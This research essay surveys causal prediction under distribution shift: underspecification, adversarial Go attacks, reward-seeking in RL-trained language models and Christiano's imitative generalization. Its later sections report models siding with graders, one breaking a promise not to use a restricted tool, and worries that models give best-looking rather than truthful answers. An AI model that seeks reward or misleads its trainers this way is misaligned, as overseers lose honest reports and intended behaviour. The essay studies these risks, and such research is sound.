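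A 3% reduction in squared error shrinks the typical error by about 1.5%. This gain is small, but it came under a real shift, and the trees gained most in the unit whose patients differed most from those in training. Anchor regression is a compromise between ordinary least squares and a causal predictor, so its success does not show that a purely causal model would have done well.

*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) feeds its network only the variables that a causal search identifies as direct causes. In one test, the researchers trained it on patients aged 75 or under and tested it on older ones. In another, they trained it on admissions before 2014 and tested it on later ones. They report high accuracy in the age test, but concede that the variables they left out may contain information that the causes do not.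 High accuracy after a shift also does not show that leaving those variables out helped. Patients just over 75 are similar to those just under it, so an ordinary model may also predict their outcomes accurately.

Nastl and Hardt suggest two tasks that are more promising for causal methods: predicting which pneumonia patients outside hospital will die, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system. The second seems especially promising, because a new computer system can change how staff record a disease without changing the disease.

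### Which shifts favor which predictor

Many of the apparent conflicts between these studies come from differences in what changed between populations. Nastl and Hardt describe a case in which causal knowledge adds nothing. If two populations differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best prediction for a person with given features is the same in both. A flexible model with plenty of data and a modest number of features will come close to that prediction without any information about causes.

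| What changes | Predictor likely to do best | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How common each combination of features is | One that uses every feature | Two survey populations with different mixes of people |
| Non-causal relations, moderately | One that uses every feature, or a compromise such as anchor regression | A new intensive-care unit |
| Non-causal relations, which reverse or vanish | One that uses only causal or other stable features | Chest tubes in X-rays of untreated patients |
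| A hidden cause of the target | One that uses stand-ins for it and adjusts to the environment | Food stamps under another state's policies |
| The target's own mechanism | None, without data from the new environment | Class sizes in Tennessee and California |

Causal predictors are clearly better only in the third row. That row includes the most dramatic failures, but evidence from ordinary tabular data suggests that its kind of shift is not the most common in such data. A developer who cares about average accuracy in the next state or hospital is probably better off using every feature, but one who fears a rare disaster has a reason to give up some accuracy for a rule that does not depend on the chest tube.

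Another reason not to generalize the tabular results to every kind of data is that experts had already chosen which features to collect. In the diabetes task, "all features" means the features that experts thought worth including in a health survey, such as smoking, diet and blood pressure. No column recorded an incidental cue like the snow behind a wolf in a photograph. Nastl and Hardt therefore largely compared a strict human selection of features with a looser one. Photographs and text come with no such selection, so a model trained on them only to predict well can use any cue they contain.

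## When training for success finds shortcuts and when it finds causes

Training for success can leave a model relying on a cue, such as the snow behind a wolf, only if that cue scores at least as well as the alternatives. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a game-playing agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than look for the coin. Both strategies earned the same reward on every training level, so no amount of training on those levels could distinguish between them.

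D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). Many rules do equally well on data like the training data, and their performance differs only when conditions change.

A shortcut is a rule that scores well in training because of a spurious correlation. Training for success can lead to a shortcut in two ways. In Colored MNIST, color predicted the training labels better than the digit did, so selection for accuracy pushed the model toward color. In the coin game, the shortcut scored as well as the intended rule, so something other than success determined which one the agent learned.

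A rule can succeed by relying on something trivial. Suppose that Y always equals its cause, X1, and that X2, an effect of Y, has so far matched both exactly. All three have mean 0 and variance 1. Every rule of the form aX1 + (1 − a)X2 then has zero error. If X2 later becomes independent noise with the same mean and variance, the rule's mean squared error becomes 2(1 − a)². The error is 0 if the rule uses only the cause and 2 if it uses only the effect, compared with 1 for always guessing zero.

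Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, gives the two features equal weight if it starts from zero, so a = 1/2 and the later error is 0.5. Recording X2 in millimeters instead of centimeters makes its numbers ten times larger without changing the information in the data. The same procedure then gets 100/101 of its prediction from X2, and the later error rises to 1.96. Researchers call a training procedure's tendency to favor some rules over others its inductive bias.

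So the selection premise is too strong in tied cases. Training for success fails to rule out the shortcut there, but it doesn't favor it either. Whether the model learns the cause depends on an inductive bias that may have nothing to do with causes.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for underspecification in a field where the right answer is known. They simulated planets moving around suns under Newton's laws and recorded the positions every week in half of the sequences and every six months in the other half. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million of these sequences to predict the next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in positions on sequences held out of training.

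Kepler could also predict orbits, from the geometry of ellipses, but Newton's laws apply to many other problems. To find out which kind of knowledge the network had, Vafa and colleagues briefly retrained it on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on each planet. A network that already used Newton's law should need only a few examples to do this. They gave the network 1% of the true forces for our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

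They then retrained it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its force predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses. The program found the correct law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities as input.

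The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass hardly affects its path. A pebble and a giant planet that start at the same place and speed follow almost the same orbit. The network therefore needed the mass but could learn little about it from positions alone, which makes part of this test harsher than it looks. This can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas also left out the distance between planet and sun, which the network could work out from its input.

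Vafa and colleagues trained several types of network to predict the next move in the board game Othello, and about 90% of the networks' top choices were legal. When they retrained one network to reconstruct the board from the list of moves, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. The original training had rewarded predicting legal moves, and the network had kept roughly as much information about the board as that required.

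Earlier researchers had reached a more favorable view of an Othello network after finding a representation of the board inside it. When they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for boards outside the training data. The two findings are compatible because a network can use a partial representation of the board for the task it was trained on without using it for a new one.

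The orbit model did well on solar systems it had not seen before, and Vafa and colleagues tested new tasks more than new physics, so their results don't show that it would predict orbits badly in new conditions. But it predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning the mechanism that generated its data. Vafa and colleagues describe an earlier network that did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data, after researchers built his laws of motion into its design. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up to the orbit study, also reports that inductive biases guide which model of the world a transformer learns.

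### Go programs that lose to simple tricks

Similar gaps appear in systems far more skilled than the orbit model, which was a moderately sized network with a narrow task. The best Go programs are far stronger than any human, yet a simple strategy beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, in 97% of games. The strategy exploits a misjudgment about ring-shaped groups of stones that amateurs easily learn to avoid. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) builds on this earlier discovery.

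Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses. In each case they trained new attackers against the defended program.

| Defense | Against attacks it had practiced on | Against newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on hand-made examples of the attack | Never lost to the original attacker | Lost 92% of games to a retrained version of that attacker |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defense | Lost a few percent of games | Lost 81% of games to an attacker trained with less than 5% as much computing |
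| A different type of network | No such practice | Still lost to the same class of attack |

The defenses helped somewhat. Attackers won less often when the programs searched more deeply before each move, and Tseng and colleagues think practice may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. Even so, a KataGo version from May 2024 lost 56% of games to a new attacker while searching about a thousand times more positions per move than it needs for superhuman play. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were variants of the original that looked only slightly different to a human. One attacker used a different method, getting a December 2023 version to give away two stones for no benefit. This attacker won 91% of games, but fewer when the program searched more deeply.

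Since changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself. A copy misjudges groups in the same way and hasn't learned to exploit the error. In those games a faulty way of judging groups presumably won about as often as a correct one, which would make this another case of underspecification. It is more discouraging that training on nine rounds of attacks failed to generalize, because by then the training data contained many games in which the fault was decisive.

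An opponent who searches for weaknesses is a much harsher test than an ordinary distribution shift. In normal games, the program's methods are still better than any that humans understand. The human way of reading a ring-shaped group is better only in the worst case, much like the causal predictor in the three-variable example.

### What success under every shift requires

The orbit network and the Go programs succeeded on a limited range of conditions. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what must be true of an agent that succeeds on a very wide one. Their agent makes a decision after seeing some facts about its environment, and its payoff depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret is the amount by which its average payoff falls short of the best possible. They assume the following:

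- The decision does not change the environment. Diagnosing a patient meets this condition, while steering a car does not, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.
- The best decision depends on how likely different states of the environment are, so that some shift would change it.
- The agent has low regret under every local intervention. In a local intervention, someone changes a variable without regard to the values of the others, for example by fixing it or adding a constant. Random mixtures of these interventions also count.
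- The agent knows which intervention has taken place but gets no practice under it.

The last condition makes the agent's task easier, so the theorem also covers agents that cope without knowing what has changed.

Under these assumptions, the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the payoff. The reconstruction is exact if regret is always zero. If regret is small, the errors in the probabilities are at most proportional to it, and the graph may be missing weak causal links. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes finely balanced ones where a variable has no effect on the average payoff. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions under any such shift.

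The proof relies on finding the points at which the best decision switches. The earlier umbrella example illustrates this. In that example, it rains 30% of the time, and umbrellas are open 90% of the time in rain and 10% of the time in dry weather. Suppose an agent bets on whether the umbrella is open and wins one dollar if the bet is correct. An observer sees only the agent's bets and doesn't know these percentages.

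Someone makes it rain with probability p and otherwise forces all umbrellas shut. An umbrella is open 90% of the time when it rains, so its chance of being open is 0.9p. The best bet switches from "shut" to "open" when p passes about 0.556, where 0.9p equals one half. An observer who sees the switch there can divide 0.5 by 0.556 to recover the 90%. Mixing other interventions in the same way gives the remaining probabilities.

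| With probability p | Otherwise | Chance of an open umbrella | Best bet switches at | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone makes it rain | Umbrellas forced shut | 0.9p | p = 0.556 | 90% are open in rain |
| Someone keeps it dry | Umbrellas forced open | 1 − 0.9p | p = 0.556 | 10% are open in dry weather |
| Nobody touches the weather | Umbrellas forced open | 1 − 0.66p | p = 0.758 | 34% are open overall, so it rains 30% of the time |

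The observer can also infer the direction of causation from the bets. If open umbrellas caused rain, making it rain would leave 34% of umbrellas open as usual. The chance in the first row would then be 0.34p, which never reaches one half, so the best bet would always be "shut". This reversed model would fit all the undisturbed data perfectly, but an agent that acted on it would win only 10 cents per bet, instead of 90, once someone made it rain every time. An agent with a regret of up to two cents could switch bets at any p between 0.544 and 0.567, and the observer's estimate of the 90% would be off by about two points at most.

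Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already received a treatment. To judge those patients' risks without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI system would need the same knowledge. The collapsed-lung classifier that detected chest tubes lacked it and had trouble with untreated patients, as the theorem would lead us to expect.

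*General agents contain world models* (2025) reports a related result for agents that pursue many different goals. The result does not apply to agents that optimize only the immediate outcome, because they can be optimal without learning how their actions change the world. In both results, the agent could not do such a wide range of things without this knowledge.

The theorem is a serious objection to any claim that methods selected for their outcomes cannot track causes. A method that succeeds under enough shifts must contain the causal information, however the developer found the method. Richens and Everitt suggest that people could extract an interpretable causal model from such a system, which would let them examine the method after it has been selected.

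Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes an agent that already succeeds under every required shift, and does not show that training will produce one. They note that an agent can't learn which causal model is right if its training data fit several equally well. The required shifts also include interventions on every relevant variable, even ones the agent never observes, and no training set comes close to covering them all. They expect agents robust to fewer shifts to have part of the causal model, but the theorem doesn't determine which part.

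### Varied training without any special method

If breadth is what matters, ordinary training on varied data might find stable relations on its own. Zheng and Teng (2026) argue in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* that it does, and that this helps explain why ERM performs so well compared with methods designed for distribution shift.

In Zheng and Teng's main example, as in the earlier one, X1 causes Y and Y causes X2. The least-squares weight on X2 is again the noise in Y divided by the combined noise in Y and X2, and the rest of the weight goes to X1. Zheng and Teng kept the noise in Y at 1 and built two datasets. The first has three environments, in which the noise in X2 is 1, 2 and 3. The second has thirty, in which it runs from 1 to 30. The noise in X2 averages 2 in the first dataset and 15.5 in the second, so the weight on X2 should fall from 0.33 to 0.06.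 In their simulation, too, the rule that ERM learned was much closer to the causal rule with thirty environments than with three.

They also varied the training environments of Colored MNIST. In the new environment, color was wrong for 90% of images.

| How often color is wrong in the two training environments | ERM, first training environment | ERM, new environment | IRM, new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
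| 10% and 20% | 83.6% | 28.3% | 15.2% |
| 10% and 50% | 76.3% | 49.5% | 57.4% |

With more varied training, ERM's accuracy rose 21 points in the new environment and fell 7 in a familiar one. It still did no better than guessing in the new environment, while a model trained on gray images scored 64.5%. When Zheng and Teng made the second environment even more different, ERM reached 56%.

Their explanation, that a larger shift between environments causes the improvement, is only partly right. ERM pools its data, so environments where color is wrong 10% and 50% of the time have the same effect as two where it is wrong 30% of the time. The improvement came from color becoming a weaker cue on average. It was right for 70% of the pooled training images instead of 85%, which put it below the digit's 75%. Similarly, a single environment with a noise of 15.5 in X2 would give least squares the same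 weights as all thirty environments.

More varied training environments can therefore fail to help. Environments where color is wrong 0% and 20% of the time differ more from each other than environments where it is wrong 10% and 20% of the time, yet color is a stronger cue in the first pair, so ERM should rely on it more. Zheng and Teng also state a general theorem that errors shrink as environments diverge, but it can't be correct as stated, because it limits the errors of any estimate, even one that ignores the data.

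Varied data still weaken a shortcut to the extent that they include cases where it fails, even if the developer doesn't label the environments or know what the shortcut is. Moving the coin around the level would make "run right" a poor strategy. A very large and varied training set will break many shortcuts of this kind by accident.

### Strategies that work everywhere

Varying the training environments does not rule out a shortcut that works in all of them. Developers train language models by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, such as programming, mathematics and writing. Each task has a grader, which is a program or another model that scores the result, so a model can use the strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that on every task. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about the grader in this way. Their paper, *Measuring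 Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes tracking the grader as a reliable way to get high reward under almost any reward function.

A model that aims to please the grader relies on a real cause of reward rather than a spurious correlation, because the grader's verdict produces the reward in every training environment. If the payoff in Richens and Everitt's theorem is the training reward, then the causal model that a robust agent must learn includes the grader. An invariance method that looked for stable causes of reward would find the grader too. But the developer wanted the model to do the task, and used reward only to measure whether it did. The theorem is only about knowledge, though, and a model can know how a grader works without aiming to please it.

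A trait can spread in training even if the grader takes no notice of it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to predict this. In its simplest form, the formula is

change in how common a trait is = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Suppose that half of a model's answers begin with a plan, and that 60% of those answers are correct, compared with 40% of the others. The covariance between having a plan and being correct is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so one round of selection raises the share of answers with plans by 0.05/0.5, or 10 percentage points, to 60%. The increase is the same whether the plans helped or only tended to accompany good answers. In a small simulation in the paper, reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait with no influence on reward became more common when it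 was positively correlated with quality, and less common when the correlation was negative. A trait that no available action had could not spread.

The last result means that the starting point matters. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* similarly argues that the strategy a model learns can depend on which ones it happens to explore early, because a strategy that succeeds early becomes more common, which leads to more successes.

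*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which van der Weij wrote with colleagues at Apollo Research and elsewhere, develops a general framework for measuring these selection pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, more varied environments favor strategies that work across all of them, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion from a simpler mathematical model, in which enough variety can make up for reward-seeking being very rare at the start.

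Suppose each successful use makes a strategy 1% more common, training consists of 1,000 successes, and a general strategy starts out a thousand times rarer than the specialized trick for each type of task. With one type of task, both strategies grow at the same rate, so the general one stays a thousand times rarer. With ten types, each trick gets 100 successes and becomes 2.7 times more common, while the general strategy can gain from all 1,000 and becomes about 21,000 times more common. It ends up almost eight times as common as any of the tricks.

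The same arithmetic favors every general strategy, including careful reasoning and a sincere effort to do what the user asked, so variety alone does not determine whether training produces these or reward-seeking. If the grader always rewards what the developer intended, these strategies all score equally, and the training is underspecified, as it was in the coin game. If the grader is wrong in 5% of tasks, a skilled reward-seeker scores higher on those tasks, which is more like Colored MNIST, where the unintended rule scored higher.

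### Measuring whether models side with the grader

Højmark and colleagues tested whether reward-seeking grows during real training. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Asking a model what it wants would not be very informative, and a capable model may distrust claims about its grader that appear in a prompt. They therefore changed the models' beliefs by further training:

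1. They wrote fictional articles and papers implying that graders reward one feature of code, such as a compact way of writing loops, and that another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents in which the two preferences were swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used the feature.

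If the first copy uses the compact style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the "grader gap" is 50 points in the grader's favor. The swap matters because the documents might make a style more familiar in general, and that would affect both copies alike.

The gap tended to widen from the early versions to the late ones. When the documents put two other authorities in conflict, with no grader involved, the gap stayed near zero. Honesty also came to depend more on the grader. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, then could not finish its task without that tool. What the model believed graders rewarded had a much larger effect on whether it kept the promise in the late version than in the early one.

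To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This seems like good evidence that the method measures something real, although the 33-point gap shows that a model can side with graders quite often without such training.

The o3 result does not directly test the prediction about variety, because the four versions differ in how long they were trained. The result also may not hold for other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce reward-seeking, or the effect may depend on details of OpenAI's training that outsiders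 can't see.

The selection premise is therefore most reliable when training is narrow, as in the coin game or in self-play. As training becomes more varied, selection for success removes the shortcuts that fail in some training situations. The methods that remain can rely on the causal structure of the task, in which case human-endorsed methods would lose much of their advantage. They can also rely on a feature of the training process itself, such as being graded, and may then fail when that feature is missing.

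A developer might respond by using many different graders. This would discourage a habit that only one of them rewards, but a model that works out what each grader rewards would still do well with all of them. Outcome supervision can penalize such a model only when it misjudges a grader, because the reward is the grader's verdict. A grader that read the model's reasoning could penalize the guessing itself, but that would already be feedback on the method.

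## Using human plausibility judgements to control generalization

When several rules fit the training data equally well, a network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Paul Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) proposed using human judgement to choose the rule instead. Beth Barnes wrote a simpler account of the idea and called it imitative generalization. The proposal is the most explicit form of the endorsement premise in alignment research, because people's judgements about which hypotheses are plausible determine how the system treats unfamiliar cases.

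### The network's prior and the human prior

A prior is the probabilities someone assigns to hypotheses before seeing any data. A network's inductive bias acts much like a prior, though nobody writes it down. Christiano calls this implicit prior "somewhat strange". For example, it may favor the rule with the smallest weights, which might not be the rule a sensible person would believe after studying the data.

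In *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) measured one part of this prior. They passed images through untrained networks, then trained a linear classifier on the output. For everyday photographs, a classifier using one network's output beat one using raw pixels by 14.7%. For X-rays and pictures of skin lesions, raw pixels did better. The design of these networks seems to build in assumptions that are useful for everyday photographs but not for medical images.

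Christiano's main concern was safety. *Notes on Learning the Prior* summarizes two worries from his companion essay, *Better priors as a safety problem*. One is that when nobody can check an answer, a model might give whatever answer would look best to its trainers instead of the truthful one. Both policies can score equally well on questions that people can check, and giving the best-looking answer may be simpler to learn. The other worry is that a system with some unrelated goal might predict well only while doing so serves that goal.

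In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes added that mistakes in the training labels favor a model that reasons about how to score well over one that would otherwise score equally well, just as a grader's mistakes favor reward-seeking.

### How the procedure works

Let D be a large set of labeled examples and D* a set of new cases without labels, possibly from different conditions. In Christiano's example, D contains forecasts from the past few years and D* contains questions about the coming years. Z is a text that people can read. It might be a few pages that explain how to extrapolate trends and give estimates of important quantities. The aim is to find the Z that maximizes

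log Prior(Z) + the sum, over every example (x, y) in D, of log P(y | x, Z)

Prior(Z) is how probable people consider Z before they see the data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability a person would assign to label y for case x if they assumed Z was true. Adding the two terms is Bayes' rule in logarithms, so the result approximates what people would believe if they could study all of D. People don't need to study all of D, because each judgement concerns either Z alone or Z and a single example.

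In Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, the steps are roughly as follows:

1. People compare pairs of candidate texts and pick the more plausible one. A network learns to predict these judgements.
2. People judge labels for examples from D on the assumption that a given Z is true. Another network learns to predict these judgements.
3. A search uses both networks to look for the Z with the highest total. As it reaches new kinds of text, people provide more judgements and the networks train on them.
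4. People use the winning Z to label a sample of cases from D*.
5. A final network learns from those labels and handles the rest of D*.

The final network faces no distribution shift, because it trains on a random sample of the cases it will handle. People have already generalized from D to D* by applying Z. A reader of Christiano's post asked whether this only moves the problem, since the network that imitates people also has a strange prior. Christiano replied that the prior matters much less when developers can draw unlimited training examples from the same source as the test cases. However, developers need access to the new cases in advance, and they must collect new human labels if conditions change again.

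### Two guidebooks for huskies

Barnes's example is a set of dog photographs in which every husky stands on snow. Z is a guidebook for labelers who know about dogs in general but not about particular breeds. One version describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and the other describes it as a picture with a lot of white in the bottom half.

Suppose there are 100 labeled photographs, and a person using either guidebook assigns 95% probability to the correct label of each. All the numbers in the table are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

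| | "Looks like a wolf" | "White at the bottom" |
|---|---|---|
| Log likelihood of the 100 labels | −5.1 | −5.1 |
| Human prior | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Total with the human prior | −9.7 | −16.6 |
| Network's prior | 1 in 100 | 4 in 100 |
| Total with the network's prior | −9.7 | −8.3 |

The two guidebooks fit the data equally well. The human prior favors the first by 1,000 to 1, while this network's prior favors the second by 4 to 1. If the human prior is used, the labelers receive the first guidebook and can recognize a husky on grass.

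However, the prior counts only once, while the likelihood counts for every photograph. If the snow guidebook led people to give the correct labels a probability of 96% instead of 95%, it would overtake the other guidebook after about 660 photographs. The effect is stronger in Colored MNIST, where color matches the training label 85% of the time and the digit only 75%. Even if people considered the digit rule a million times more plausible, about 100 images would reverse the ranking. The human prior can therefore decide between rules that fit the data equally well, but on a large dataset it cannot outweigh a shortcut that fits better.

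A third guidebook avoids this problem: "Huskies look like wolves, and in this collection they happen to stand on snow." It fits the training photographs at least as well as the snow rule, people find it plausible, and someone labeling a different collection would know to ignore the snow. A readable Z can record both a correlation and the fact that it is local. This works only if the search finds such a text and people know which correlations are local. Whether people know this is an empirical question about human causal judgement.

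### Explanations that have to earn their score

It would be simpler to train a network to explain each prediction and to penalize explanations that sound suspicious, but this would not ensure that the explanations match how the network makes its predictions. The network could label a photo "husky" because it detects snow, then write a paragraph about pointed ears. Training would reward both the correct label and the plausible explanation, and the network would still fail to recognize huskies on grass.

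In imitative generalization, people make the predictions, and Z scores well only if it helps them. A guidebook about ears gets no credit for what a network has learned about snow. The method people approve therefore produces the labels for D*, as the execution premise requires. But the final network only has to imitate those labels, so its internal workings may still differ from the guidebook.

### Judging a long hypothesis

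People often misjudge how likely even a simple claim is, which is one reason they need science. A defender can reply that science corrects people mostly by collecting data, which the procedure also uses. The defender can add that someone still has to choose among the theories that fit the data, and that if people came to trust a network's prior more than their own, they could adopt the network's. This reply shows that human judgement is hard to avoid, but it gives no reason to expect that judgement to be good in an unfamiliar field. For example, people know much less about which rules for protein folding are plausible than about how dogs relate to the backgrounds in photos.

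Length creates a further difficulty, which Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, describes in *Learning the smooth prior*. Take four near-identical sentences saying that huskies are big, fluffy dogs that resemble wolves, each with a probability of 90%. Since they tend to be true or false together, the probability that all four are true is also about 90%. Adding "tomatoes are usually red", also at 90%, lowers the total to about 80%. Treating all five sentences as independent would give 59%. A generative model could also produce a long series of sentences that changes gradually from huskies to tomatoes, with no clear boundary between groups of related claims.

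Checking the claims a few at a time can miss contradictions among them. *Notes on Learning the Prior* illustrates this with a roll of a four-sided die. Suppose the claims are that the roll is "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4". Any two of them have a 25% chance of both being true, and all three have the same chance of being true together. If "2 or 3" replaces "1 or 4", each pair still has a 25% chance, but all three can't be true at once, and a person who examined only pairs wouldn't notice the change.

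Irving also uses an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who argues that economic stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if supply does not. A person who reads one part of Z at a time might approve of both policies without noticing the conflict.

The task is easier if people only compare texts, because they can fairly easily rank two guidebooks that differ by one sentence. Rohin Shah, who discussed the problem with Irving, suggested using debate for the remaining difficulty. Two copies of a model would argue about the probability of Z, dividing the text until they disagreed about a single sentence, and a person would judge that sentence. But the sentence's probability can depend on everything else in Z, and Irving did not know what form of debate a person could reliably judge.

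### Knowledge that does not fit into words

A guidebook also has to compete with a network trained directly on D. It is easier to learn to recognize a breed from examples than from a written description. A text containing everything a vision model has learned would be extremely long, and for something like protein folding it is unclear what the text would contain.

Barnes therefore considers making Z a network annotated with notes such as "this neuron detects dog ears". People would use the notes to make predictions, and many false notes would make those predictions less accurate. For example, labelling a boat detector as an ear detector would not help anyone identify dogs. But labelling the snow detector as a husky detector would not reduce accuracy in training. To catch this error, people would have to notice that the result doesn't depend on ears, fur or tail.

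An even less informative Z would be the instruction "copy the output of this network". It fits the data very well, but trusting it on D* brings back the original problem. Barnes told Filan that the human prior must penalize this hypothesis. The size of the penalty needed depends on how well the readable alternatives predict. Suppose that people who copy the network give each correct label a probability of 99%, while people who use the best guidebook give it 95%. Over 10,000 examples, the guidebook would need a prior probability more than 10¹⁷⁹ times that of the copying instruction to offset this difference. Ordinary distrust of black boxes isn't that strong, so the scheme needs a readable Z that predicts almost as well as the network.

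In 2020, Christiano hoped that a second model could represent a very large Z and present it to people in small pieces. In later comments on his post, he expected Z to be about the size of the network and to look "quite a lot like the weights". He also wondered whether the scheme partly restated the original problem. If he is right, imitative generalization would depend on interpretability research, which tries to explain what the parts of a trained network do. This seems to me the most serious objection, because more data makes it worse.

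### Searching for Z, and failures too rare to see

Ordinary training can calculate how each small change in the weights would affect the error, but a search over texts has no equivalent calculation to guide it. The procedure also has to learn how people would use each candidate text. Christiano and Barnes suggest having people write and revise hypotheses, then training a model to imitate how they explore. Language models have probably made this much easier than it looked in 2020, since they can already propose readable hypotheses in large numbers.

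Even a perfect Z would leave the final network with rare failures. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Christiano's post, imagined a network that trains on N human answers and then answers 10N questions, with a 1 in 10N chance of giving a catastrophic answer each time. It would have about a 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophic answer, and a 63% chance of giving at least one in use.

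Christiano agreed that random sampling guarantees only average quality, and he expected the final network to remain vulnerable to images altered to fool it. He replied that developers can train against rare failures only if they can tell a good answer from a bad one, which the scheme is meant to let them do. That is a fair reply, but it makes the scheme only part of a solution. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that a model might work out from the date that training has ended, and then the cases it meets in use would not really resemble its training sample.

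### What researchers have built

Nobody appears to have built and tested the whole procedure. In 2021, Barnes told Filan that researchers did not have "anything in mind here that actually seems like it would work". *Notes on Learning the Prior*, written after Irving's post appeared in 2022, has a section called "Is it time to give up?" and leaves the question open.

Others have built similar systems, mostly for different reasons. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes one component, a prior over hypotheses in ordinary language, which a small network learns from human judgements.

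The closest test is the medical system that Yang and colleagues built, called KnoBo. It is a concept bottleneck model, which first estimates the answers to readable questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a certain kind of cloudiness, and then combines those answers into a diagnosis. Its objective also adds log priors to a log likelihood:

log P(questions) + log P(weights) + log P(labels | images, questions, weights)

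A language model draws the questions from medical documents and labels whether each answer should count for or against a diagnosis. Training penalizes weights that don't match those labels.

To test KnoBo, Yang and colleagues built ten datasets with deliberate shortcuts. In one, X-rays with a finding came from patients of one sex and X-rays without it came from patients of the other, and the test data reversed the pairing. Ordinary image models lost more than 63% accuracy on average between familiar and reversed data. On the reversed data, KnoBo beat fine-tuned networks by 41.8% for X-rays and 22.9% for skin lesions, and it lost little accuracy on familiar data.

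These large gains suggest that prior knowledge expressed in words can block a shortcut that fits the training data. But the tests completely reversed every shortcut, which is the kind of shift that most favors such a method. The prior also came from documents and a language model, and nobody judged whole hypotheses for plausibility. The detectors used to answer the questions are trained classifiers, so they can also be wrong under a shift.

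Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) point out another risk in such systems in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*. If a bird has a blue breast, a person asked whether the breast is gray would answer no, but a detector might output 0.2. The final classifier can use that 0.2 as a hint that the breast is blue. People can then approve every question on the list while the system relies on information the questions don't cover. The risk is greatest when the detectors and the final classifier are trained together, and KnoBo trains them separately.

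Feng and colleagues' system, BC-LLM, searches for the questions as it learns. It repeatedly drops one question, has a language model suggest replacements after seeing part of the data, and uses the rest to decide whether to accept one. A typical run keeps about five questions and makes about five passes through them. This is some evidence that searching over readable hypotheses can be computationally practical. Feng and colleagues report that BC-LLM performs better on unfamiliar data than the methods they compared it with.

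With enough data, BC-LLM provably settles on the most predictive questions, even if the language model's prior is poor. This guarantee is reassuring when new cases resemble the old ones, but it offers no protection in the husky example, because "Is there snow?" predicts the training labels as well as any question about the dog. If the snow question predicted them slightly better, BC-LLM would be guaranteed to settle on it with enough data.

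## Whether human understanding identifies what stays stable

Imitative generalization relies on people to judge which rules will hold in new conditions. The best evidence on how well they do this comes from fields where people have used both an understood method and a merely successful one for the same task. Nastl and Hardt found no advantage from using features that experts had chosen as causes, but experts had also picked the other features in those datasets. Weather forecasting allows a clearer comparison.

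### Forecasting weather without precedent

A physics-based weather model uses equations for air movement, heat and moisture to calculate how the atmosphere will change. A trained weather model is a neural network that learns to predict the same changes from decades of past weather. Trained models are now more accurate on average. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, note that GenCast, a trained model, beat the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 97.2% of 1,320 measures.

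Weather records are a natural test of extrapolation, because the training data contain nothing so hot, cold or windy at that place and time of year. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three trained models with HRES, the European Centre's single high-resolution physics forecast. It counts a record wherever a small area of land was hotter, colder or windier than at any time in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

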